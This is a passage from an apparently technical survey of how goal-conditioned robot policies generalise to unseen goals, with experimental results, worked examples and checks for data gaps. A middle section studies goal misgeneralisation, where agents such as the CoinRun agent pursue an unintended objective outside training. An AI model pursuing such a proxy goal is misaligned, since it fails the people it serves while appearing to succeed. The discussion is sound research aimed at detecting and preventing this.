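On a real robot arm, the average success rate at unseen goals was 50%, compared with 39% for bilinear transduction and 18% for the flow policy. In one task, the robot put a mug on a plate, and it failed more often when the plate was farther from the demonstrated area. In the other, it inserted a pipette into a test tube, after demonstrations for 10 of the 32 holes in a rack. The advantage over bilinear transduction was clearer with the pipette (50% against 34%) than with the mug (51% against 45%, with standard errors of about 5 points each). The researchers trained each method only once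 for these tests.

With a pretrained vision network, Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded at unseen goals 76% of the time on average, compared with 45% when it learned its own. The same pretrained network slightly reduced the ordinary flow policy's success, from 37% to 30%, so the visual features alone do not explain the gain. The pretrained network seems to help mainly by giving Bilinear Flow Policy a space in which differences are informative.

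### Two checks before deployment

The theorem suggests two measurements a trainer can make before the robot attempts an unseen goal. One is the policy's loss on held-out examples with familiar goals, which should predict its error at unseen goals if the low-rank form holds. Jung and colleagues tested this by comparing saved versions of policies for the same task. Among Bilinear Flow Policies, the 20 percent with the highest held-out loss ranked about 48 percentile points worse on unseen goals than the 20 percent with the lowest. For the ordinary flow policy, lower held-out loss did not consistently go with lower error on unseen goals.

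For the other measurement, the trainer stores 20,000 residuals from training and checks whether each commanded goal's residual falls among them. Within a single trained policy, commands whose residuals were poorly covered by the stored ones tended to have larger errors. A user could therefore refuse some of these commands or ask for a demonstration first.

Both checks rank policies or commands but do not give a success rate. The researchers compared them with errors in predicting an expert's actions on the expert's own trajectories, so the comparison leaves out the drift that occurs when a policy's own actions determine which states it reaches. The coverage check can detect a residual outside the training range, but not a failure of the low-rank form when the residual and the anchor both resemble the training data.

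### Known symmetries

Physical knowledge sometimes supplies the rule directly. If rotating the whole scene should simply rotate the robot's movement, then for every rotation R

π(Ra | Rs, Rg) = π(a | s, g).

A policy with this property is *equivariant* under rotation. One demonstration of pushing an object north then determines how the policy pushes it in every other direction, including directions absent from the data. Netanyahu and colleagues mention two familiar examples, convolutional networks that handle patterns in new places and networks that handle three-dimensional shapes in new orientations.

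The assumption of rotational symmetry fails if anything relevant does not rotate with the scene, such as gravity, a wall or the limits of the robot's joints. An equivariant policy that Jung and colleagues compared with their own method succeeded on 78% of unseen goals when given exact states and 42% when given images. The camera angle explains part of the difference. When the camera looks straight down, rotating objects on a table rotates their image, but when it looks from an angle, the image changes in a more complicated way. Moving the camera overhead raised success in one pushing task from 59% to 80%.

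When a robot hand had to move a ball, replacing the chosen set of symmetries with another cut success at unseen goals from 26% to 6%. With the better set, the policy succeeded every time on familiar goals, but performance on those goals did not reliably show which set was better.

Bilinear transduction can sometimes learn a symmetry from data, but the data must contain enough related examples to reveal the pattern. Netanyahu and colleagues tested it on a repeating pattern that grew with each repetition. Their method extrapolated successfully, while a network with built-in equivariance failed.

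### Which assumptions can the record refute?

A single counterexample in the record is enough to refute some of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Recorded evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The right action changes by at most L per unit of distance | Two goals whose actions differ by more than L times the distance between them |
| The answers form a rank-one table | Four known entries in two rows and two columns that do not fit the pattern, or a contradiction like the one in the six-state record |
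| Mirrored situations call for mirrored actions | A situation and its mirror image, both in the record, with actions that do not match |

These tests assume that the recorded actions are accurate and right for their goals. If several actions work equally well, two different actions in mirrored situations prove nothing.

Planning invariance, by contrast, can't be false in a deterministic world with complete states, because an optimal policy there can always be invariant to an optimal planner. But the states may be incomplete, or the policy may not have mastered every nearby goal. In the earlier locked-door example, the record might contain some trips that reached B with the key and others that reached it without. If going left worked only on the trips with the key, that would be evidence that the state is missing something.

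A record may also lack the data needed to test an assumption. The small table with entries 2, 4 and 3 has a rank-one completion, but so does a table with any other three nonzero numbers, so these entries cannot test the rank-one assumption. If every demonstrated goal is to the right of the robot, the record contains no mirrored goals to compare.

Passing such tests cannot confirm that an assumption holds beyond the support. The assumption might fail only for a goal that the behaviour policy never reaches. As with Yu's two environments, the record could then be the same as if the assumption held, and every test on that record would give the same result in both cases.

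A trainer can get more informative evidence by holding out some of the demonstrations. With demonstrations for ten holes in the pipette rack, for example, they could train on eight and test whether the policy extrapolates to the other two. Success would show that the assumed structure holds across those ten holes, but the trainer would still have to assume that it continues to the far end of the rack.

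## What do neural networks do where the data do not decide?

A neural network returns an action for every state and goal, including those where neither the recorded transitions nor the designer's assumptions determine what the action should be. In those cases, the action depends on how the designer built and trained the network.

### How training picks one of the tied solutions

The equation x + y = 10 does not determine x, but a training procedure applied to it still ends at some value. *Gradient descent*, the standard way to train networks, starts from initial values and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the loss (x + y − 10)², each step changes x and y by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at x = 0 and y = 0 ends at x = 5 and y = 5, while a run that starts at x = 4 and y = 0 ends at x = 7 and y =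 3, both with a loss of zero.

A random seed usually sets the starting values of a real network's thousands or billions of weights. The order of the examples, the size of the steps, the stopping time and any penalty on large weights also affect where training ends. The architecture determines which inputs share weights, and when two state-goal pairs share a weight, training on one also changes the output for the other.

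The six-state world is small enough to work this out. Suppose a model stores one number for each state and one for each goal, adds the two, and goes right if the sum is positive. The sum is the log-odds of "right". Both of these solutions give a sum of 1 or −1, with the correct sign, on all five pairs from next-state training:

| | State A | State B | State D | Goal B | Goal C | Goal E | Goal F | Sum at A with goal E |
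|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 (left) |
| Second solution | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 (right) |

The two solutions have the same loss, but only the second reaches E. With the logarithmic loss, long training by gradient descent brings the weights into the same proportions as the smallest weights that fit the examples, which are those of the first solution. The policy therefore goes left to F. If training started near the second solution and stopped early, the policy would go right. Later-state relabelling doesn't help, because the smallest weights that fit its seven pairs also give a negative sum at A with goal E.

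The simplified path-predicting transformer described earlier also adds two weights, but it would go from A to B on the way to E because its outputs are the names of the next nodes instead of "left" and "right". Here, whether the policy reaches its goal depends on how the designer labels the actions.

Facts about the world that are missing from the record don't affect which solution training produces. At D with goal F, the first solution goes left. This move is untried, so the record would be the same whether it led to F or somewhere else, and the same code and seed would produce the same network. A correct answer at D would mean that the training method's tendencies matched the world there, and the record contains no evidence that they do.

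### Underspecification

The usual name for this problem, *underspecification*, comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave very differently in deployment.

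To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues repeated training while changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. They then compared the models on *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. Models with nearly the same ordinary test performance differed on the stress tests in all four areas studied: image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

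They distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A model that predicts the diagnosis as well as possible must use those marks, so every well-fitted model will have the same defect when the marks are missing. The averaging of a skilled operator's behaviour over different goals, described earlier, is also structural, because every perfectly trained policy copies it. The action at A with goal E, by contrast, is underspecified.

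Different results from different seeds are evidence of underspecification, but agreement between seeds does not rule it out. For example, the additive model above would go left at A after long training from any ordinary starting point, so every run would end at F.

### Straight lines and constants

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how networks built from *ReLU* units behave outside their training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear, and far enough from the data it becomes a straight line in any direction. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, the R² was always above 0.99. For very wide two-layer networks, they also proved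 that the slope approaches a constant at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

A straight line extrapolates correctly only if the true function is linear in that direction. Xu and colleagues' networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Even for a linear function, their proof of correct extrapolation requires training data in every direction from the origin. If one input never varies in training, its effect is indistinguishable from that of a constant, and the network may give it the wrong slope.

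Straight-line growth can produce extreme confidence in a policy that outputs probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of "right" equal 0.5 times the distance in centimetres between the robot and the goal. The probability of "right" is then 99.3% at 10 centimetres and 99.995% at 20, even if the record contains no goal further than 10 centimetres away.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern with images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. They call this best answer the *optimal constant solution*. For a classifier with the logarithmic loss, it is the overall frequency of each label. The pattern held on eight datasets, with three loss functions and several architectures, but there were exceptions,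 including adversarial inputs.

Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which its training inputs vary. An unfamiliar image has less of its content in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the *biases*, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced roughly the optimal constant solution.

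Whether this default is safe depends on the loss. In one experiment, a model learned to predict rewards of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one would earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Next-state training has no safe default unless the recorded actions include one. The constant solution there is the overall mix of recorded actions, and a robot in an unfamiliar place may have no reason to repeat that mix.

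The two accounts describe different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues moved inputs away from the origin, while many of Kang and colleagues' inputs were noisy, rotated or redrawn images. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) combines the accounts by describing a network as continuing whatever it had at the edge of its data, either a sloping line or a constant. Neither account helps much in predicting what a network does at A with goal E. The network has seen both states many times and only the combination is new, so the signal may not shrink, and the output may not have a long line to follow.

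Recent tests suggest that these tendencies depend heavily on design choices. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares a sine wave with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Between −π and π the two curves differ by at most 0.007, so slightly noisy data from that range would fit both. At 2π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. A network given the sine and cosine of the input instead of the input itself continues the wave, because every later input then maps to a point on a circle that the training data already cover.

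*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports that a small change in architecture cut the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on the hyperbolic tangent. A way of extrapolating that suits one function can therefore be worse for another.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Training separated these digits in the network's internal features, but the unseen digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. A policy's features could similarly fail to separate two new kinds of goals, and the policy would then have to respond to both in nearly the same way.

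### What could happen at A with goal E

At A, a network can fit the record perfectly and still use any of these rules for pairs outside it:

| Rule for a pair outside the record | Chance of going right at A with goal E |
|---|---|
| Follow the recorded action frequencies at A, whatever the goal | 50% |
| Follow the action frequencies of the whole record | 60% |
| Take the most frequent action in the whole record | 100% |
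| Treat E as if it were B | 100% |
| Treat E as if it were F | 0% |
| Take the action recorded with goal E elsewhere | 0% |

These are also the chances of reaching E, because next-state training does determine the second move, from B to E. The percentages in the first two rows come from the five recorded transitions. From A, the robot goes right once and left once, and it goes right in three of the five transitions overall. The second row is what Kang and colleagues' pattern would give if it applied here.

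The third rule succeeds only because of how often each trip appears in the record. If trip 3 made up 60% of the record and the other two 20% each, "left" would be the most frequent action, at 57%. The rule would then send the robot to F, although the route to E would be unchanged.

The six-state record rules out a network whose output doesn't depend on the goal in any state, but many real datasets do not. If every recording made in one kitchen shows a robot opening the same drawer, a network can predict the actions from the kitchen alone. When a user later asks the robot to open a cupboard in that kitchen, it may open the drawer instead.

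Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that policies trained on large collections of robot data rely on features irrelevant to the task. They trace this to limited variety within the datasets that make up each collection and large differences between them. Together, these make the scene a good clue to the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that more data reduces the problem only if it introduces the relevant variation. In the kitchen example, another thousand recordings of the drawer would not help, but recordings of the cupboard in the same kitchen would.

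### Equal accuracy, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. The experiment is close to the situation here because it used supervised training on data that fit two rules. Under the *counting* rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the *nesting* rule, every closing parenthesis must also have an earlier opening one to match. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so the data could not separate the rules. They then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

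Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training. On the separating strings, most models fell into distinct groups, one following the counting rule and another the nesting rule. Some one-layer models instead classified these strings by their first symbol. That rule would have been wrong on half of the invalid training strings, so these models must have used it only on unfamiliar inputs. A model that performs well on familiar inputs may therefore use a different rule elsewhere.

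The number of layers and the penalty on large weights most influenced which rule a model learned. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while deeper models learned either rule, depending on the other settings and the seed. The penalty made counting more likely in models with one or three layers and nesting more likely in models with two. Which rule is simplest evidently depends on the network, even if training tends to produce the simplest one.

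The choice can also change during training. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studies language models that learn to form English questions from data that mostly fit two grammatical rules. Training loss was stable and similar across seeds, but in some runs accuracy on sentences that separated the rules kept rising and falling. The final model's behaviour in those runs therefore depended on when training stopped.

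Li and colleagues could often predict a model's rule without running the model on a separating string. They instead examined its *attention*, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, on ordinary strings. Models whose attention tracked unmatched closing parentheses usually followed the nesting rule. Using attention gave better predictions than using the training settings alone. Surprisingly, some of these attention patterns worked against the nesting rule, so they helped predict the rule even though they did not produce it.

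### Goals learned from ambiguous training

So far, "goal" has meant an input to the policy. Reinforcement learning researchers also use the word for an outcome that an agent's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not anyone commanded it. In two of the next three studies, agents learn from rewards for their own actions, and in the third, which is theoretical, they may do so. Next-state training instead fits recorded actions. In both cases, success in training is compatible with several behaviours elsewhere, but the results don't show how often next-state training would produce each behaviour.

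*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another objective if both have exactly the same set of best policies under every distribution of situations used in training. The paper's example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer labels all the training code correctly, "predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" give the same answers on that code, but they give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

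An agent *misgeneralises* its goal if it performs well on the training distributions but skilfully pursues a different objective on new ones and does poorly by the original objective. Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever training is ambiguous between the original objective U and another objective Ũ that diverges strongly from it elsewhere, and training could return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. An agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions can still be optimal for U on all the training distributions, so training could return it.

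The proof assumes that training could return any such agent. This is a strong assumption, because real training methods favour some solutions over others. The proof gives no probability for the bad solution, but it does rule out a guarantee based only on behaviour in training.

### Predicting goals from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured which goals a real training method favours. Their agents moved through small mazes and received a reward for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects. The objects came from 24 kinds, some with colours or shapes absent from training, which gave 276 test environments. Each agent had 100 attempts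 in each environment.

The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although training had never required such a choice. For each agent, the researchers fitted a single score per object to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

An agent's preferences depended on its whole training history. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When both training objects shared a feature, such as the colour red, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned much less about the new shape. In such cases, reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably. In general, shape mattered more than colour, as other studies of image networks have found.

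Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It describes an agent with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. A fitted table of similarities determines how much training on one feature raises the value of another. For example, if all ten numbers start at zero, the published table implies that training on a red cross gives a black cross 69% of the red cross's value and a red ring only 25%.

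The researchers added agents that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze, for a total of 298, and compared versions of the model:

| Information the model uses | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All training stages, in order | 87.71% |
| All training stages, without their order | 87.10% |
| Only the last stage | 77.28% |

These percentages come from the same agents the researchers used to fit the model, but the model's prediction loss was only about 1% higher on held-out training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted two-stage agents much better than random guessing did. The order of the training stages added little on average, though it had a large effect in some cases. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and network design in one kind of maze, and each training history had a single seed.

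### When the separating cases are rare

Even partial ambiguity about the goal can cause trouble. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to that corner works almost as well as going to the cheese.

Let α be the share of training mazes in which these two goals require different behaviour, and let returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε and training stops within ε of the best possible return, training may stop at this policy. Similarly, in the earlier argument about rare state-goal pairs, a low average loss could occur alongside a large error on those pairs.

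In the experiments, mice trained the standard way went to the corner until about 10% of the mazes separated the goals. About 1% was enough in a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and about 10% in a third task, collecting keys to open chests.

The proposed remedy is to choose training mazes by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. An algorithm called the adversary searches for mazes with high regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more such mazes. If the agent's regret is at most ε for every mix of mazes the adversary could choose, its regret in deployment is also at most ε, because the deployment mix is one of those mixes.

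In the first cheese task, every regret-based method succeeded even when only 1% of the original mazes separated the goals, and some succeeded with fewer, but the methods still failed when such mazes were rare enough. In the keys task, one regret-based method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible return poorly. The approach requires a simulator that can produce the separating mazes and a reward that is correct in them. It adds the missing evidence to training, so it doesn't help a learner that has only a fixed record.

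### How far can people rely on generalisation?

In *Just Ask for Generalization*, Jang (2021) argues for relying on generalization. He claims that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever built-in assumptions, and that supervised learning is the best way to absorb such data. To get behaviour for a new goal, he proposes training on many related goals, for instance by relabelling, and then commanding the new one. One of his examples is an image generator that drew a baby panda in headphones looking into a mirror, a picture he thought was unlikely to be in its training data.

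Later evidence partly supports this position. Brown and Young found consistent preferences where training had required none, and larger networks did better on new combinations in the box-carrying tasks described earlier. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. If arbitrary details such as the seed matter less in larger models, behaviour outside the data may become more predictable. However, the models agreed less on rare words, where the data were thinnest, than on common ones. Agreement between models is also not evidence that they are right.

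The opposing position is that no amount of regular behaviour so far guarantees the same behaviour after a new kind of change. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* points out that, for any finite range of data, infinitely many processes agree within the range and differ outside it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which success in training is badly misleading. Rewarding a language model for correct answers to questions with one label reduced its accuracy on the same questions with another label from 40% to zero.

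This argument is correct, but it applies to every prediction from experience, so by itself it doesn't show that failure is likely. It is more useful to ask whether past tests varied what will change in deployment. Suppose a robot succeeds on 950 of 1,000 unrecorded commands chosen at random from those its users send. Its success rate on further commands from the same users, in the same building, is probably between 93% and 97%, even though the training data do not determine its behaviour on any of them. If the robot moves to a building with a different layout, the 1,000 trials are much weaker evidence of how it will do.

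Diverse data bring more state-goal pairs into the support, where training determines the behaviour, and leave the remaining pairs closer to recorded ones. Neither benefit extends to a factor that never varied in the data, such as the drawer in the kitchen example, so Jang's recipe is least convincing for goals that involve such a factor. It is most convincing when the new goal combines things that varied separately in training.

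Predictions based on the training history have the same limit. Brown and Young's table of similarities comes from image networks learning to find coloured shapes in mazes. Using it for a different network or task would itself be an extrapolation, and the researchers would need new agents to check it.

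## How can a gap be found before deployment, and what closes it?

A trainer can find a gap by comparing the commands users will give with the state-goal pairs in the record. Testing the policy on more data from the same source doesn't reveal the gap, because those data are missing the same pairs.

### Why a good validation score is no evidence

Trainers usually hold out part of the data and measure the loss on it. This can detect overfitting but not a gap, because a state-goal pair with probability zero in the training data also has probability zero in the held-out data. In the six-state world, two policies that differ only in whether they go right or left at A with goal E would have the same loss, even on a million held-out transitions.

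Validation can also make next-state training look better than it is. The goal in each held-out example is a state that followed the action, so it is a strong clue to that action. On the six-state record, the lowest possible average loss without a goal is 0.55, because left and right are equally common at A and at B. With the next state as the goal, it is zero. Yu shows that this reduction in the lowest loss equals the information the outcome carries about the action. In deployment, the outcome hasn't happened yet, and the commanded goal may not be a possible outcome.

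Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share an inductive bias, as with the copies of the additive model that all go left at A with goal E. Their confidence would not reveal the gap either, because the smallest weights that fit the record give this pair log-odds as large as those of the five recorded pairs.

### Four checks that can find a gap

If states are discrete, the trainer can list the pairs:

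1. Go through every trajectory and store each state with the next state, or with all later states if training uses them. Keep the actions and a count.
2. Look up each expected command, including the states the robot will pass through on the way.
3. For each missing pair, search for a chain of recorded transitions from the state to the goal.

In the six-state world, the search finds the same two extra pairs as dynamic programming, and the other 21 missing pairs need new data. A missing pair may be rare rather than impossible. If 1,000 independent examples don't include it, its probability could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The list also doesn't show whether the states leave out a variable, such as the key in the locked-door example.

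With continuous states, the trainer can measure the distance from each command to the nearest recorded pair of state and goal. The distance should cover state and goal together. Suppose one recorded trip covers the first 3 metres of a corridor and another runs from 6 to 9 metres. If a robot is at 1 metre and its goal is at 8 metres, both positions appear in the data, but the nearest recorded pair is 5 metres away. To set a threshold, the trainer can hold out whole trajectories, measure how far their pairs are from the remaining data, and flag commands beyond the 99th percentile of those distances. Holding out single steps would make the threshold too strict, because neighbouring steps of a trajectory are almost identical.

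Measuring how far new observations are from the training data can miss a gap if the distance is poorly chosen. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* discusses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right-hand wall. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it. The new images differed from the old ones mainly in the position of the small yellow coin, so a distance computed from pixels would be small.

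If the trainer has a sample of real commands, a classifier can learn to tell deployment pairs from training pairs. Given equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier outputs

c(s, g) = ρ′(s, g) / [ρ(s, g) + ρ′(s, g)],

where ρ and ρ′ are the pair's probabilities in training and deployment. Suppose users at A command F half the time and E half the time. Under next-state training, A with F makes up a fifth of the examples, so c is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. For A with E it is 1, because every example of that pair comes from deployment. Values near 1 therefore mark pairs that are missing or very rare in training. The overall accuracy of the classifier is less informative. It also rises when users merely ask for some recorded pairs more often than others, or when their photographs have different lighting.

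The last check is to train several models that differ in more than the random seed and compare their actions on the expected commands. For example, the additive model and the path-predicting model described earlier would output different actions at A with goal E. If two models fit the data equally well but output different actions for a state and goal, the data alone don't determine the action there, though it may also be undetermined where the models agree.

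Ordinary ensembles can miss a gap for this reason. In the CoinRun experiments that Plaut reports, calling for help when the members of an ensemble disagreed did no better than calling at random. SVDD, a method that learns a boundary around familiar inputs, did no better either. Plaut suggests that the moved coin is a subtler change than researchers usually use to test such detectors.

### Which data close which gap

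More data of the same kind help only with rare pairs. The other gaps need something different:

| Gap | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The record has no action in the state | F with goal B | Trips that start at F |
| No recorded trip reaches the goal | B with goal A | Trips that pass through B and later reach A |
| The state and the goal occur only in separate trips | A with goal E | One trip from A through B to E, or a method that joins recorded steps |
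| Nobody tried the action | Left at D | Trials of that action |
| No action leads to the commanded next state | C as the next state after A | A different command, such as B |
| A hidden variable influenced the recorded actions | The demonstrator who sees a coin toss | A record of the variable, or actions chosen at random |
| The pair is rare | One transition in a million | Much more data, or trips that seek out the pair |

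For states that the policy reaches through its own mistakes, an expert can label the right action, as in DAgger.

### What one trial is worth

In Yu's two-action family, introduced earlier, the recorded action earns 1/2. The untried action, action 1, earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Any learner limited to the record has a worst-case regret (shortfall from the best policy) of at least 1/4, and exact imitation has a worst-case regret of 1/2. After a single trial of action 1, a learner can achieve zero regret.

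This calculation leaves out the loss from the trial itself, which is 1/2 in the bad environment. Over 100 decisions, imitation could lose 50 in total and choosing at random could lose 25. Trying action 1 once and then keeping the better action loses at most 1/2.

One trial is enough here because the outcomes are certain. If action 1 succeeded 60% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, the learner would need about 65 trials to tell them apart with 95% reliability. The learner must also choose the action independently of whatever influenced the record. In Yu's coin-toss example, action 1 always produces outcome 1 in one world and produces it half the time in the other. More demonstrations would never distinguish the two worlds, because the demonstrator takes action 1 only on heads. If the learner takes action 1 without regard to the coin, five trials are usually enough, because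 in the second world all five would give outcome 1 only about 3% of the time.

Yu recommends testing a model's predictions for several specified actions from the same state. Running such a test isn't always safe. Plaut describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so a learner that can tell them apart only by trying one has no safe first action.

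### Letting the policy collect its own data

One way to get new pairs without an expert is to have the policy act on commanded goals and then retrain it on what happened, in a loop, as Ghosh and colleagues proposed. On a robot pushing task and the game Lunar Lander, learning was much slower when a fixed policy collected all the data. Limiting relabelled goals to three steps ahead also hurt performance.

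They prove that each round maximises a lower bound on the success rate J:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J_GCSL is the supervised objective, T is the number of steps, C is a constant, and α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, the middle term is 0.98, close to 1, the highest possible success rate. α is also a maximum over all states and goals, including pairs missing from the data, where training doesn't limit how much the policy changes. The bound gives reason to expect improvement from small updates, but it guarantees little for new goals.

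The loop gets an example of A with goal E only if the policy happens to reach E from A. If the policy goes left 99% of the time, the first example takes about 100 trips on average, and a policy that fits the data perfectly then goes right every time. If the policy always goes left, the loop never gets an example. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores mainly through the policy's randomness.

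A simple remedy is to mix some uniformly random actions into each new policy, which also makes the loop easier to analyse. For the plain loop, Štrupl and colleagues prove stability over unlimited rounds only in two special cases, but their results for the mixed version are not limited to those cases. Both analyses assume finitely many states and nearly deterministic transitions.

### When more rounds make the policy worse

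Repeating the loop can lower performance because each round averages the behaviour for different goals before improving it. In the earlier example of a skilled operator who pursues goal X nine times as often as goal Y, one round of training cuts the success rate for Y from 90% to 50%. If each trained policy collects the next batch of data with the same mix of goals, the rate falls to 40%, 33% and 29% over the next three rounds. It approaches 10%, which is the success rate for Y if the policy always took the action that suits X.

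*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* proves that such declines can continue in every round. In one example with three actions and three goals, repeated training produced the best policy for one goal but made performance on the other two worse than at the start. The full correction of Eysenbach and colleagues, described earlier, undoes the averaging. In the example with X and Y, a policy that begins undecided would choose the right action for Y 90% of the time after one round and 98.8% after two.

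The correction needs the original goals, which a trainer who runs the loop can record. When the researchers made some goals much more common than others in standard tasks, the correction improved the median result by 62%. Their proof of near-optimal behaviour also requires discarding any trajectory that would have been noticeably more or less likely under the relabelled goal. They skipped this step in their experiments, so the proof doesn't cover those results.

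If only one goal matters, a simpler solution is to command only that goal during data collection. With no other goals to average over, exact updates lead to the best policy for that goal. But neither solution introduces an action that the policy never takes.

### Measures that need no new data

Some methods try to improve performance on unseen goals by changing how training uses a fixed record. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, gave more weight to unusual state-goal pairs. They trained several value functions and used the disagreement between them as a sign that a pair was rare. They also gave more weight to actions with better estimated results. On 17 simulated robot tasks with unseen goals, such as pushing a box to the side of the table missing from the data, the average success rates were:

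| Method | Success on unseen goals |
|---|---|
| Imitation without relabelling | 21.7% |
| Plain later-state relabelling | 28.8% |
| The best earlier weighted method | 62.1% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 67.9% |
| The same, with a more cautious value estimate | 70.9% |

The weight on unusual pairs added 4.5 percentage points, compared with 24.3 for the main weight on better actions. Yang and colleagues justify their weighting by proving that a uniform distribution over pairs minimises the worst-case shift, but reweighting can produce that distribution only if every pair already has positive probability. The gains on unseen goals must therefore come from how the networks generalise.

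Another approach pairs recorded actions with goals from anywhere in the dataset, including other trajectories. Many of these goals are unreachable. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) trains a classifier to favour the reachable ones. Its positive examples are goals that followed the action in the same trajectory, its other examples are random goals, and its only input is the estimated value of the action for the goal. This classifier resembles the one described above, but it estimates whether the robot can reach a goal, not whether users will command it.

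This raised the average score of one standard algorithm from 32.8 to 49.4 on a task where a robot hand turns a block. When only a tenth of the data came from experts, the score on that task didn't improve, but the score on a pushing task rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Both this method and swapping goals between trajectories can help join recorded routes. However, the first method draws its goals from the dataset and depends on accurate value estimates, which are hardest to get for pairs that no trajectory contains.

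Sometimes the gap exists only because the goal is too specific. A user who wants a cube in a certain place doesn't usually care where the robot's arm ends up, but a goal that is a complete state includes the arm's position. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) adds an input that marks which parts of the goal state matter. Any state that matches those parts counts as success, so one recorded arrival provides examples for many requests. In the six-state world, if C and E were in the same room, the trip from A to C would provide an example at A for "reach that room", but not for reaching E in particular.

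Across five manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, this raised average success from 24.5% to 55.0%. When training goals included only the parts that the benchmark checks, average success was 60.6%, but that requires choosing those parts in advance. Supervised imitation improved from 21% to 65% on one single-cube task and from 24% to 89% on another. In an ant maze, however, success fell from 82% to 54% for one value-based algorithm and from 61% to 30% for another. Vélez García and colleagues note that training may not reliably teach rare or unsupported goal sets.

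These results come from different tasks and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the three methods. Goal sets seem the most promising for requests that depend on only part of the state, because they bring some requests into the support of the training data instead of relying on the network to extrapolate.

### Refusing a command or asking for help

If a check flags a command and new data aren't available, the robot can refuse the command or hand control to a person. But many commands outside the data would have succeeded. At the 70.9% success rate in the table above, refusing 100 unseen goals gives up about 71 successes to avoid 29 failures. Refusing them is worthwhile only if a failure does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a success does good.

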